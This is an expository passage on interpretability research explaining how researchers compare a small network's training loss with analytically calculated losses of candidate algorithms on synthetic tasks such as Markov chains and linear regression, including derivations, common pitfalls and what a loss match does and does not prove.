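# Comparing a model's loss with the calculated loss of a candidate algorithm

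## What is being compared, and why?

One way to find out what a small neural network has learned is to train it on an artificial task and compare its score with one calculated in advance for a known algorithm on the same task. If the network's score levels off at the calculated value, researchers take this as evidence that the network has learned that algorithm, or something close to it. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning research concerned with explaining how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

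### Loss and the training curve

Training a network means adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, to lower its loss. The loss is the average penalty for the network's predictions. When the network predicts a number, the usual penalty is squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value. When it predicts which of several symbols comes next, it outputs a probability for each, and the usual penalty is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next.

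An exercise in Calvin University's *Calvin AI/ML Handout* (2026) calculates the loss of a football forecast. A rating system gave the Seahawks a 54.4% chance of beating the Patriots in the Super Bowl. They won, so the loss was −log₂ 0.544, or about 0.88 bits. If the Patriots had won, it would have been −log₂ 0.456, or about 1.13 bits. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

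A predictor that assigns equal probability to each of k possible symbols has a loss of −ln(1/k) = ln k, regardless of the data. With ten symbols, that is 2.30 nats. Programmers routinely check that an untrained classifier starts near this value, and a lab sheet from the Czech Technical University repeats the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's advice to do so. Comparing a model's loss with that of a candidate algorithm follows the same reasoning. Someone knows the loss of a simple rule, sees that the network has about the same loss, and concludes that the network is for the moment doing what the rule does.

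A training curve plots the loss against the number of training steps. On many synthetic tasks, the loss drops, stays nearly flat for a long stretch called a plateau, then drops again. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, remarked that research on optimisation generally treats such intermediate stages as obstacles, and that the standard loss plot reinforces this habit because it shows only that training has not finished. Comparison with candidate algorithms is based on a different view, that a network on a plateau may already be doing something quite definite and that the height of the plateau is a clue to what it is doing.

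### Why the tasks are artificial

The loss at which a model plateaus means little without other losses to compare it with, especially the lowest possible loss. For ordinary text, that minimum is unknown. Nobody knows the true probability of the next word in a newspaper article, so nobody can say how much of a language model's loss comes from the model's shortcomings and how much from the unpredictability of the text. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives this as the reason for not using natural language. A synthetic task avoids the problem because the researcher wrote the program that generates the data.

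Suppose the program picks one die at random from a box of unevenly weighted dice and rolls it again and again, and the network must predict each roll from the rolls before it. Probability theory settles what the best strategy is. Start with the odds of the program picking each die, revise those odds after every roll by Bayes' rule, and predict with the average of the dice's own probabilities, weighted by the current odds. If θ stands for the die and c for the rolls so far:

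p(next roll | c) = Σ_θ p(θ | c) · p(next roll | θ)

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses dice as an example and shows that a mixture of this form has the lowest possible expected cross-entropy. For a given context, expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predictor's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the next symbol in that context, and the formula above computes those probabilities. The mixture is therefore the Bayes-optimal predictor, the rule with the lowest possible expected loss given the process that generates the data. No network trained on the task can have a lower expected loss. This minimum is usually above zero, because even someone who knew which die was in play could not predict each roll with certainty.

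The dice task also calls for in-context learning, which means adapting to a new task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then ends on *chien*. A large language model continues with *dog*. In the dice task, the examples are the earlier rolls, and the new task is whichever die the program has picked.

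In-context tasks suit the method because a researcher can make them too varied for the network to memorize the answers. In one task that Agarwal and colleagues use, the program randomly pairs 20 inputs one-to-one with 20 outputs and reveals the pairs one at a time. The best prediction for a new input is a uniform guess over the outputs that have not yet appeared. With k outputs left, the lowest possible loss is log₂ k bits, which falls from about 4.32 for the first pair to 1 when two outputs remain. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings and the network trained on 100,000 of them, so memorizing those would give it almost no help with a new one.

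### The inference in four steps

Given a task of this kind, the argument runs as follows.

1. Name some candidate algorithms. A candidate algorithm is a fully specified prediction rule that the researcher suspects the network of following. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. They considered a uniform guess, a unigram rule that predicts from how often each symbol has appeared so far, and a bigram rule that predicts from which symbols have followed the current one.
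2. Calculate the loss that each candidate would have on the task, its analytic loss. Sometimes a formula gives the value. Where none exists, the researcher runs the rule on a large sample of data and takes the average.
3. Draw each value as a horizontal line across the training curve.
4. Where the curve flattens on a line, conclude something about what the network is doing during that stretch.

The lines depend only on the task and the rules. Nobody fits them to the network, and this is what makes a match persuasive: the curve could have flattened at any height, and it flattened at one that a simple rule predicts, as it did on the unigram line for Edelman and colleagues. (A researcher may of course see the plateau first and then go looking for a rule with the right loss. The more rules one tries, the less a match is worth.)

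Part of the comparison's appeal for interpretability is practical, since it needs no access to the weights, only to the loss or, for closer checks, to the model's outputs. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicts the outputs of transformers almost perfectly throughout training on three kinds of task, without using their weights. The predictions come from a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors, with three free parameters. One predictor assumes that the current task is among those used in training, and the other assumes that it is a fresh draw from the full range of tasks.

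The other advantage of a candidate algorithm is that it is a precise hypothesis, so researchers know what to look for when they later examine the network. A network that follows the bigram rule must keep track of which symbol came before each position. Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this if the first layer draws on the previous symbol and the second draws on symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, an arrangement known as an induction head. They then found this arrangement in the attention patterns of their trained networks, which record the positions each layer draws on and are much harder to interpret without a candidate in mind.

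Wurgaft and colleagues sort research on in-context learning by whether it explains what strategy a model follows, when in training it does so, or how the network implements it. A loss comparison gives evidence about the strategy and its timing, but it can only suggest where to look for the implementation.

### Same loss, same predictions, same mechanism

When a network's loss curve flattens at an algorithm's calculated loss, a researcher might draw any of three conclusions. The weakest is that the network has the same loss as the algorithm, which is visible on the plot. A stronger conclusion is that the two make the same predictions, meaning that they output the same probabilities for any given input. The strongest is that they have the same mechanism, meaning that the network produces its outputs through the same internal computation as the algorithm. A shared mechanism guarantees shared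 predictions, and shared predictions guarantee a shared loss, but neither guarantee holds in reverse.

Two predictors can make different predictions and still have the same loss, even when there are only two possible symbols. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 50% has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A predictor that always gives heads 96.4% has the same average loss, because its loss is very small on heads and large on tails, so the two would look identical on a training curve.

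A researcher has to compare outputs input by input to establish that predictions agree. For probabilities, the usual measure is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. For numerical predictions, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, used the average squared difference between two predictors' answers to the same questions, and described it as measuring agreement in output "regardless of the algorithm used". Agarwal and colleagues mainly compared how spread out the network's probabilities are with how spread out the optimal ones are. They point out that different distributions can be equally spread out, so they also computed the KL divergence. On the pairing task it was 0.00082 nats for inputs that had not yet appeared in the sequence, which is good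 evidence that the network's predictions there are very nearly optimal.

A matching loss is not evidence of how the network arrives at its predictions, so claims about mechanism need evidence from inside the network. Even a network that guesses uniformly, giving each of k symbols probability 1/k, may do so because the weights of its last layer are all zero or because it computes an elaborate set of scores that happen to be equal. Akyürek and colleagues first matched their transformers' outputs to those of textbook regression methods, then separately checked whether the networks' internal activations contained the intermediate quantities that such methods compute. They found some of these quantities and called the evidence preliminary.

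### Where the practice came from

The practice of comparing trained networks with optimal predictors developed in meta-learning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. In the late 2010s these systems were mostly recurrent networks, which carry a memory state from one step to the next. Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind supplied much of the theory in 2019. They argued that this kind of training pushes a network towards Bayes-optimal predictions, so that it behaves as if it had a probabilistic model of its tasks, although nobody built one in. They also claimed that the network's memory should come to hold the statistics that optimal prediction requires, which for the dice would be a count of each face.

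Rabinowitz's experiments, from the same month, compared recurrent networks with Bayesian regression by the order in which they learn the components of a problem. An ordinary network, trained on a single regression problem, took about nine times as long to learn a component when it was 50 times weaker. A meta-trained network took only 1.05 times as long, and Bayesian regression also learns all the components together. The similarity was in the pattern of learning, which is much weaker than a match in predictions. The idea was not new, since Rabinowitz cites empirical comparisons of meta-trained systems with Bayes-optimal algorithms from as early as 2017.

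Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both of Ortega and colleagues' claims. They chose 14 tasks with known optimal solutions: ten prediction problems, and four in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from that of the optimal agents. To compare structure, the researchers looked for a translation from the internal states of one system to those of the other that would preserve the outputs. The optimal agents could stand in for the networks in this way, but the reverse was not always true. A likely reason is that the optimal agent for a coin-flipping task keeps only a tally, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state, while a network may end up in two different states. The paper's title is therefore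 a little stronger than its results, since the networks and the optimal agents shared only part of their mechanism.

In 2022, researchers began applying this comparison to transformers and in-context learning. Garg and colleagues, who call their training procedure an instance of meta-learning, trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 variables. They plotted its error beside that of least squares, the optimal method for the task, and of two cruder methods. The transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares and far from those of the other two. They concluded that the transformer encodes some effective learning algorithm, but didn't say which. Akyürek and colleagues investigated which algorithm it might be later that year.

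Researchers have continued to use the comparison. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) applies it to tasks in which the network must also infer what kind of rule produced the data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy report plateaus near the losses of known predictors. They treat the loss, the divergence from each predictor and the attention patterns as separate measurements. They had reason to keep these separate, because a simplified network that they built to be unable to form an induction head could still approach the loss of the bigram rule.

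## How is a candidate algorithm's loss calculated?

An analytic loss is an average over everything random in the setup, including the task the program draws, the data it generates and the next symbol or number. For a simple rule on a simple task, this average can be calculated by hand. Markov chains and linear regression, two tasks that recur in this research, show how to do the calculation and where formulas are no longer available.

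### A two-state Markov chain

Edelman and colleagues trained their transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The simplest version of their task has two symbols, A and B. After an A, the chain switches to B with probability p, and after a B it switches to A with probability q. For each sequence, the program draws a new p and q independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. We assume for now that the context is so long that its frequencies equal the chain's true probabilities.

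The calculations all use one quantity. When the next symbol is B with probability p, and a rule gives B exactly that probability, the rule's expected cross-entropy is the entropy

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of ln 2 at p = ½.

A uniform guess has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, on every chain.

The unigram rule predicts from the overall frequencies of A and B. In the long run, the chain switches from A to B as often as from B to A, so the share of A times p equals the share of B times q. The share of B is therefore u = p/(p + q), and the share of A is q/(p + q). These shares are the chain's stationary distribution, and the rule's loss on one chain is h(u).

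Averaging over chains requires the distribution of u. For any value of u up to ½, the pairs (p, q) that give B a smaller share than u fill a triangle in the unit square, with area u/(2(1 − u)). Differentiating gives a density of 1/(2(1 − u)²). The density above ½ is the mirror image, and the two halves contribute equally, so

unigram loss = ∫₀^½ h(u)/(1 − u)² du = 2 ln 2 − π²/12 ≈ 0.564 nats

(With v = 1 − u, the term containing ln v integrates to (ln 2)²/2, and the term containing ln(1 − v) integrates to 2 ln 2 − π²/12 − (ln 2)²/2.)

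The bigram rule knows which symbol came last. Its loss is h(p) after an A and h(q) after a B, and since A makes up a share q/(p + q) of the sequence, its loss on one chain is

[q · h(p) + p · h(q)] / (p + q)

The same calculation works for any number of symbols. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives it for a general transition matrix T, in which each row lists the next-symbol probabilities for one current symbol. The loss is the average entropy of the rows, weighted by each symbol's probability in the stationary distribution π, which satisfies πT = π.

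In the two-symbol case, both terms have the same average, so it is enough to work out one and double it. Integrating q/(p + q) over q gives s(p) = 1 − p ln(1 + 1/p), which is the average share of time that a chain spends in a state with switching probability p. Then

bigram loss = 2 ∫₀¹ h(p) s(p) dp = 1/6 + π²/9 − (2/3)(ln 2 + (ln 2)²) ≈ 0.481 nats

The loss weights each row's entropy by the share of the sequence that the chain spends in that state. Each row is a uniformly drawn probability p, and the average of h(p) over p is exactly ½, so an unweighted average would give 0.5 nats. The true loss is lower because predictable rows get more weight on average. A state that the chain almost never leaves has an entropy near zero and takes up nearly all of the sequence, since s(0) = 1. A state that the chain almost always leaves also has an entropy near zero, and takes up a share of about 0.31.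 The average of those two shares is 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the least predictable kind of state, with p = ½.

For example, when p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the chain spends five-sixths of its time in A. The row entropies are 0.325 and 0.693. Weighting them by the time spent in each state gives the bigram rule a loss of 0.386, while an unweighted average would give 0.509. The unigram rule's loss is h(1/6), or 0.451, so the unweighted average would make the bigram rule look worse than the unigram rule when it is actually better.

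Numerical integration confirms all three values. It divides the unit square into 1,000 × 1,000 cells, evaluates each rule's loss at the centre of every cell, and averages the results. The averages are 0.6931, 0.5638 and 0.4809. Without the weights, the last one is 0.5000.

No rule with a longer memory than the bigram rule can do better on this task in the long-context limit. *Effective Context in Transformers* (2026) states the general principle that, for a source with known probabilities, the lowest loss a predictor can reach using only the last w symbols is the entropy of the next symbol given those w symbols. This loss never rises as w grows, and it stops falling once w covers every earlier symbol that the next one depends on. The unigram rule corresponds to w = 0 and the bigram rule to w = 1, which is enough for a Markov chain.

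### The cost of a finite context

Real contexts are finite, so a rule must estimate the probabilities from counts. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) defines a family of counting rules. Each rule finds earlier places in the context where the preceding symbols match the most recent ones (one symbol for the bigram rule, two for the trigram rule), and predicts from the frequencies of the symbols that followed. The unigram rule skips the matching and uses the frequencies of all symbols in the context.

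Predicting with raw frequencies gives an infinite expected loss. If A has come up three times and the next symbol was A each time, the raw estimate for B is zero, so the loss is infinite if B comes next. This can happen in any finite context, which makes the expected loss infinite too. The usual remedy is the add-one estimate, (count + 1)/(total + k), where k is the number of possible symbols. In the example, it gives B a probability of 1/5. When the program draws each row of the matrix uniformly, the add-one estimate is the average of all the values the true probability could have, weighted by how plausible each one is given the counts.

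Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, work out the exact loss of this estimate for a coin whose probability of heads is uniform between 0 and 1. After ℓ flips, every number of heads from 0 to ℓ is equally likely, and after j − 1 heads the estimate for the next flip is j/(ℓ + 2). The expected loss is therefore

(1/(ℓ + 1)) · [h(1/(ℓ + 2)) + h(2/(ℓ + 2)) + … + h((ℓ + 1)/(ℓ + 2))]

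This is 0.693 nats before the first flip, 0.539 after ten flips and 0.505 after a hundred. The limit is 0.5, the average entropy of a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly, and the excess over that limit is roughly 1/(2ℓ) when ℓ is large.

A two-state chain behaves like two coins, one for each current symbol. After t symbols, the bigram rule has seen about t × (share of A) transitions out of A, so its excess loss after an A is about 1/(2t × share of A). The chain is in A only for that share of the time, so the share cancels and A contributes 1/(2t) to the expected excess loss. B contributes the same, so the rule's loss at position t is about 0.481 + 1/t, or roughly 0.49 after a hundred symbols.

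Two small mismatches remain. Edelman and colleagues draw the first symbol from the stationary distribution, so it carries a little information about p and q that the bigram rule does not use. They note that the difference becomes negligible as the context grows. Similarly, the unigram rule's add-one estimate treats every value of u as equally likely beforehand, although by the density above, values near ½ are four times as likely as values near 0 or 1.

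### Linear regression without noise

In the regression task, the program draws a vector w of d numbers from a standard normal distribution. It gives the network n examples, each with an input x (also d standard normal numbers) and the answer y = w · x. The network must then predict the answer for a new input. A linear rule computes an estimate ŵ of w from the examples, then predicts ŵ · x for the new input. Because the new input is independent of the examples and has uncorrelated components with variance 1, the expected squared error equals the expected squared length of w − ŵ. Dividing by d gives a normalised error, which is 1 for a rule that always predicts zero.

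Least squares looks for a vector that fits the examples exactly. With fewer than d examples there are infinitely many, and the minimum-norm version picks the shortest. That vector is the projection of w onto the n-dimensional space that the inputs span, so the error is the part of w outside the space. The inputs point in random directions, so on average the space captures a fraction n/d of the squared length of w. The normalised error is

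1 − n/d for n up to d, and 0 from then on

A cruder candidate takes a single step of gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, starting from ŵ = 0. The gradient of the average squared error on the examples points along the sum of yᵢxᵢ, so one step gives ŵ = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, where η is the step size. Since yᵢ = w · xᵢ, this is ηSw, where S is the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. Two averages are needed. The average of S is the identity matrix. The average of S² is the identity times (n + d + 1)/n, because each of the n products of an example with itself contributes d + 2, each of the n(n − 1) products of two different examples contributes 1, and the total is divided by n². The normalised error is therefore

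1 − 2η + η²(n + d + 1)/n

It is smallest at η = n/(n + d + 1), where it equals (d + 1)/(n + d + 1).

This rule matters because a simple network can learn it. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that training takes a one-layer transformer with linear attention (attention without its usual normalising step) to exactly this rule, provided that the starting weights are suitable, the inputs are uncorrelated and the prompts all have n examples. The step size is then fixed in the network's weights and does not adjust to the length of the prompt. With d = 20 and a step size tuned for 20 examples, the formula gives an error of 0.762 for 10 examples and 0.387 for 40. The best step size for each length would give 0.677 and 0.344. However long the prompt is, the fixed rule's error does not fall below (21/41)², or 0.262. A candidate described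 as "one gradient step" is therefore fully specified only when its step size is given.

### Linear regression with noise

Suppose each answer also contains normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². No rule can predict the noise in the answer it is asked for, so no rule can have a normalised error below σ²/d.

The gradient step changes only slightly. Its best step size becomes n/(n + d + 1 + σ²), and its normalised error becomes σ²/d + (d + 1 + σ²)/(n + d + 1 + σ²). Least squares suffers far more, because it fits the noise along with the signal. A standard result on the inverses of random matrices gives its normalised error as

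- 1 − n/d + (σ²/d)(1 + n/(d − n − 1)) when n is less than d − 1
- (σ²/d)(1 + d/(n − d − 1)) when n is greater than d + 1

The expected error is infinite between those two ranges. There are about as many examples as unknowns there, so the examples only just determine the answer, and a little noise can make it wrong by any amount.

The optimal rule is ridge regression, which holds the estimate back from fitting the noise. If X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y is the list of answers,

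ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. This is the average of w given the examples, when w comes from a standard normal distribution. It is therefore what the generalising predictor, the Bayesian rule that assumes a fresh draw from the full task distribution, amounts to in this task. The uncertainty that remains about w has covariance σ²(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹. The expected squared error is the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries, averaged over the inputs, plus σ² for the noise in the new answer.

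The average has a simple form when d is large. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, write α for n/d, the number of examples per dimension, and ρ for the noise variance as a fraction of the signal variance, which is σ²/d here. The normalised error tends to

ρ · (1 + (1/α) · M(ρ/α))

where

M(ν) = 2 / (ν + 1 − 1/α + √((ν + 1 − 1/α)² + 4ν/α))

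M(ν) is the limit of the average of 1/(λ + ν) over the eigenvalues λ of the matrix S from the previous section. For example, with d = 20, n = 20 and σ² = 1, α is 1 and ρ is 0.05. The square root is then 0.45, M is 2/0.5 = 4, and the error is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The formula also gives the correct limits. As the noise goes to zero with fewer than d examples, it gives the least-squares value 1 − n/d. With very many examples, it tends to ρ(1 + 1/α), just above the minimum.

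The table gives the normalised error of each rule for d = 20. In the last three columns, σ² = 1 and the lowest possible value is 0.05.

| Examples | Least squares, no noise | One gradient step, no noise | Least squares, noise | One gradient step, noise | Ridge regression, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.677 | 0.606 | 0.738 | 0.592 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.512 | infinite | 0.574 | 0.250 |
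| 40 | 0 | 0.344 | 0.103 | 0.405 | 0.096 |

The ridge values come from the large-dimension formula. For d = 20, the true error is a few per cent higher than the formula's value at 20 examples, and closer to it at the other two lengths. The formula is accurate enough to distinguish ridge regression from a gradient step, but not from least squares at 10 or 40 examples, where the errors of the two rules differ by only a few per cent. Simulation would be better for that comparison.

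### When no formula exists

With two symbols, the stationary distribution of a random Markov chain has the simple density given above. With three or more, as Edelman and colleagues note, it has no simple description, so the unigram and bigram losses, which both depend on it, are harder to calculate. The unweighted average of the row entropies is still easy to calculate (½ + ⅓, or 0.833 nats, for three symbols drawn uniformly), but it is not the bigram loss.

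The memorising predictor is a harder case. It applies when training uses a fixed list of M regression vectors w₁ to w_M, and it assumes that the current task is one of them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give its formula. For each vector on the list, add up the squared errors that it would make on the examples so far:

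Rᵢ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)²

Then average the vectors, giving more weight to those that fit better:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Rᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Rᵢ/2σ²)

This is the same mixture as for the dice, with regression vectors in place of dice. It is known as discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE).

Before the first example, all the weights are equal, and the expected squared error on the training tasks, averaged over possible lists, is σ² + d(1 − 1/M). After that, the weights depend on the examples through a ratio of sums of exponentials, and the expected error has no closed form.

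In such cases the researcher has to estimate the loss by sampling, drawing the tasks and data exactly as the training program does. For a chain with many symbols, a program draws a matrix, solves for its stationary distribution numerically, computes the weighted entropy, and repeats this for the next matrix. Lu and colleagues simulated the memorising predictor for d = 100 in 1,000 to 5,000 runs.

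A reference value estimated by sampling has some sampling error. For the coin with a uniformly drawn bias, in a long context, the penalty on a single flip has a mean of 0.5 nats and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, so scoring one flip in each of 10,000 sequences gives a standard error of 0.005 nats. The researcher wrote the program and knows each coin's true bias, so they can reduce this error by recording the expected penalty for each coin instead of the penalty on a sampled flip. This lowers the standard deviation to 0.187 nats, and the same precision then takes about a seventh as many samples.

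The memorising predictor needs two further precautions. The first is to use the list of vectors from the training run in question, since a fresh list of the same length can have quite a different loss. With two vectors and d = 8, the error before the first example, excluding noise, averages 4 across lists, with a standard deviation of 2. The second is to subtract the smallest Rᵢ from all of them before taking exponentials, which leaves the weights unchanged. Otherwise, on a task that isn't on the list, Rᵢ/2σ² can be in the hundreds for every vector, in which case all the exponentials round to zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

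### Common errors

A correct formula can still give the wrong reference loss, probably most often because it is evaluated at different positions from the model's loss. A transformer predicts at every position in the sequence, and its training loss is usually the average over all of them, including the early ones where no rule can do well. For example, noise-free least squares with d = 20 and predictions after 0, 1, 2, ..., 39 examples has a normalised error of zero at the last position, but its average over the 40 positions is 0.2625. The loss of a network that followed the rule perfectly would level off at 0.2625, and someone who compared it with zero would wrongly conclude that the network had failed.

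The effect is smaller for the coin, where the average loss over the first hundred flips is 0.519 nats and the loss on the hundredth is 0.505. Papers differ in which positions they score. Raventós and colleagues average over all 16 positions of their sequences, while Lu and colleagues score only the final answer. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) trains on every position of sequences 1,000 symbols long but reports the loss over the last 20. Each choice is reasonable, as long as the rule and the network are scored on the same positions.

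Mixing up nats and bits can produce a false match as well as a false mismatch. The bigram rule's loss of 0.481 nats is 0.694 bits, and the loss of a uniform guess is 0.693 nats. If a researcher measured the network's loss in bits but plotted the candidate algorithms' losses in nats, a network that had solved the two-state task would appear to match a uniform guess almost exactly. Software for training networks generally uses nats, but papers that draw on information theory often use bits, as *Effective Context in Transformers* does.

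Some loss measures include the noise floor (the part of the loss that even perfect knowledge of the task could not remove) and others leave it out. Edelman and colleagues plot the KL divergence from the true probabilities, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the chain. On that scale, the long-context values for the two-state chain become 0.212 for the uniform guess, 0.083 for the unigram rule and zero for the bigram rule. In regression, Raventós and colleagues include the noise in the new answer. With their settings of d = 8 and σ² = 0.25, it adds 0.031 to every normalised error, which is a large part of the total when a rule's error is low. Constant factors can also differ between measures. Zhang and colleagues define their training loss with a factor of ½ on the squared error, so all the gradient-step values in the table would have to be halved to compare them with it.

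The last error is to calculate the loss of a Bayesian rule with the wrong prior, which is its assumption about how the program draws tasks. The add-one estimate is correct only for rows drawn uniformly. Lepage and colleagues use chains with 30 symbols and draw the rows from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities, with parameter α = 0.1. Most of the probability in a row then falls on a few symbols, and the correct estimate is (count + α)/(total + kα). Suppose a symbol has come up ten times, always followed by the same symbol. The correct estimate of the probability that the same symbol will follow again is 10.1/13, or 78%, while the add-one estimate is 11/40, or 28%. If it does follow again, the loss is 0.25 nats for the correct rule and 1.29 nats for the add-one rule. A network that had learned the task well would therefore have a loss far below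 that of the add-one rule and would seem to have outperformed the optimal rule.

In regression, the same question arises about which tasks to test on. Raventós and colleagues calculate two pairs of reference values, because the memorising predictor is optimal on tasks from the training list and ridge regression is optimal on new ones. The memorising predictor's loss on its training tasks doesn't show what its loss would be on new tasks, where it can only blend the vectors on its list.

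## What does a match in loss prove?

A network that reaches the lowest possible loss must predict almost exactly as the Bayes-optimal predictor does on typical training inputs, but a network that matches the loss of a worse rule may predict quite differently from that rule. Both facts follow from a short calculation.

### Matching the lowest possible loss

Let p(y | c) be the true probability of the next symbol y in context c, which is what the Bayes-optimal predictor outputs, and let q(y | c) be the network's probability. The network's expected cross-entropy in that context splits into two parts:

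−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of the next symbol, which no predictor can avoid. The second is the KL divergence of q from p. Averaging over contexts gives

excess loss = average over c of KL(p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c))

A KL divergence is never negative, so errors in one context cannot cancel errors in another. If the excess loss is zero, the predictions are optimal in every context that occurs in training.

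*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proved this identity for transformers trained on artificial datasets and used it to rank prediction methods. The lowest possible loss is the same for every method, so it cancels when one method's loss is subtracted from another's. The method with the lower loss is therefore closer on average to the exact Bayesian predictions, even when nobody can compute them. On one such task, the paper's transformer had a lower loss than two standard approximations, so it was the closest of the three. The ranking doesn't show how close it was, because that requires knowing the lowest possible loss.

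A small excess loss also limits the errors in the probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence in nats. An excess loss of 0.001 nats therefore means that the network misplaces at most about 2.2% of the probability on average. It could still be badly wrong in rare contexts. If one context in a thousand has a divergence of 1 nat and the rest have none, the excess loss is also 0.001 nats. Contexts that never occur in training don't affect the training loss.

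Squared error has a similar identity. If m(x) is the average answer given everything the network has seen, and f(x) is the network's prediction, then

average of (y − f)² = average of (y − m)² + average of (m − f)²

The cross term is zero because y − m averages to zero for every input, so the excess loss is the mean squared distance between the network's predictions and the optimal ones. For example, if ridge regression has a normalised error of 0.25 and a network has 0.26, their predictions typically differ by a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise-free answers.

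This identity is weaker in one respect, because it concerns only the average answer. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example in which two weights are unknown and the only observation is that they add up to 1. One Bayesian predictor assumes normally distributed weights, and another assumes that each weight is probably near zero but may be large. Both give 0 as their average answer for the difference between the weights, so squared error cannot distinguish them, even though the first predictor gives the highest probability to values near 0 and the second has two peaks, one on each side of 0.

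Cross-entropy compares whole distributions, but only for the next symbol. For a coin of unknown bias, predictions for the first n flips depend only on the first n moments of the prior (the averages of the bias, its square, and so on), so two different priors can produce identical predictions for those flips. Aswadi and colleagues therefore sample many continuations of a sequence from the network and estimate the bias from each one. The spread of the estimates shows the distribution over biases implicit in the network's predictions. On a task like the dice, their networks changed from the memorising to the generalising predictor as the number of training tasks grew. The change appeared in the recovered distributions, but not in a comparison of predictions over 16 draws.

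### Matching a higher loss

Suppose instead that the network's loss equals that of a suboptimal rule r. The identity then shows only that the network and r have the same average divergence from the optimal predictions. They could differ from those predictions in completely different ways.

For example, on the two-state Markov chain, the long-context loss is 0.481 nats for the bigram rule, 0.564 for the unigram rule and 0.693 for a uniform guess. A predictor can mix the bigram rule's probabilities with a uniform guess, giving the uniform guess weight λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the predictor's loss rises continuously from 0.481 to 0.693, so it must equal the unigram rule's loss at some value of λ. Numerical integration gives λ ≈ 0.56. If the bigram rule gives B a probability of 0.1, this mixture gives it 0.324.

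The mixture has the unigram rule's average loss, but its predictions depend on the last symbol, which the unigram rule ignores. Their losses on individual chains are also different:

| Chain | Bigram rule | Unigram rule | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, q = 0.1 (long runs of one symbol) | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.465 |
| p = 0.1, q = 0.9 (each symbol is A 90% of the time, whatever came before) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.465 |
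| Average over all chains | 0.481 | 0.564 | 0.564 |

Mixing the bigram rule with any other rule whose loss is above 0.564 would give another example, so infinitely many predictors have exactly this loss. A network that improves gradually from uniform guessing to the bigram rule must also pass through 0.564. A loss curve that merely crosses the unigram line is therefore no evidence for the unigram rule, but one that stays on the line for a long time is better evidence, because the coincidence then needs an explanation.

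With squared error, the mean squared gap between two predictors with the same loss can be as large as four times their excess loss. For example, a rule whose predictions are always half the optimal ones has the same loss as a network whose predictions are always one and a half times the optimal ones. For noise-free regression with 20 variables and 20 examples, one gradient step has a normalised error of 0.512, all of it excess. A network with the same error could differ from the gradient step by a mean square of 2.05, about twice the mean square of the answers. The bound is useful only for candidates that are nearly optimal. Least squares with 40 noisy examples has an excess of about 0.007, so a network with the same loss can differ from it by a mean square of at most about 0.03.

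We can recover the guarantee for a worse rule by showing separately what information the network uses. Among predictors that use only the symbol frequencies, the unigram rule is the best possible in a long context, so the excess-loss identity applies within that group with the unigram rule as the optimum. If reordering the context never changes a network's output, and its loss is 0.564, its predictions must be those of the unigram rule.

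### How close is close enough?

No trained network matches a calculated loss exactly, so a researcher has to decide how large a difference to accept. Part of the difference is sampling error, which depends heavily on how the researcher makes the comparison.

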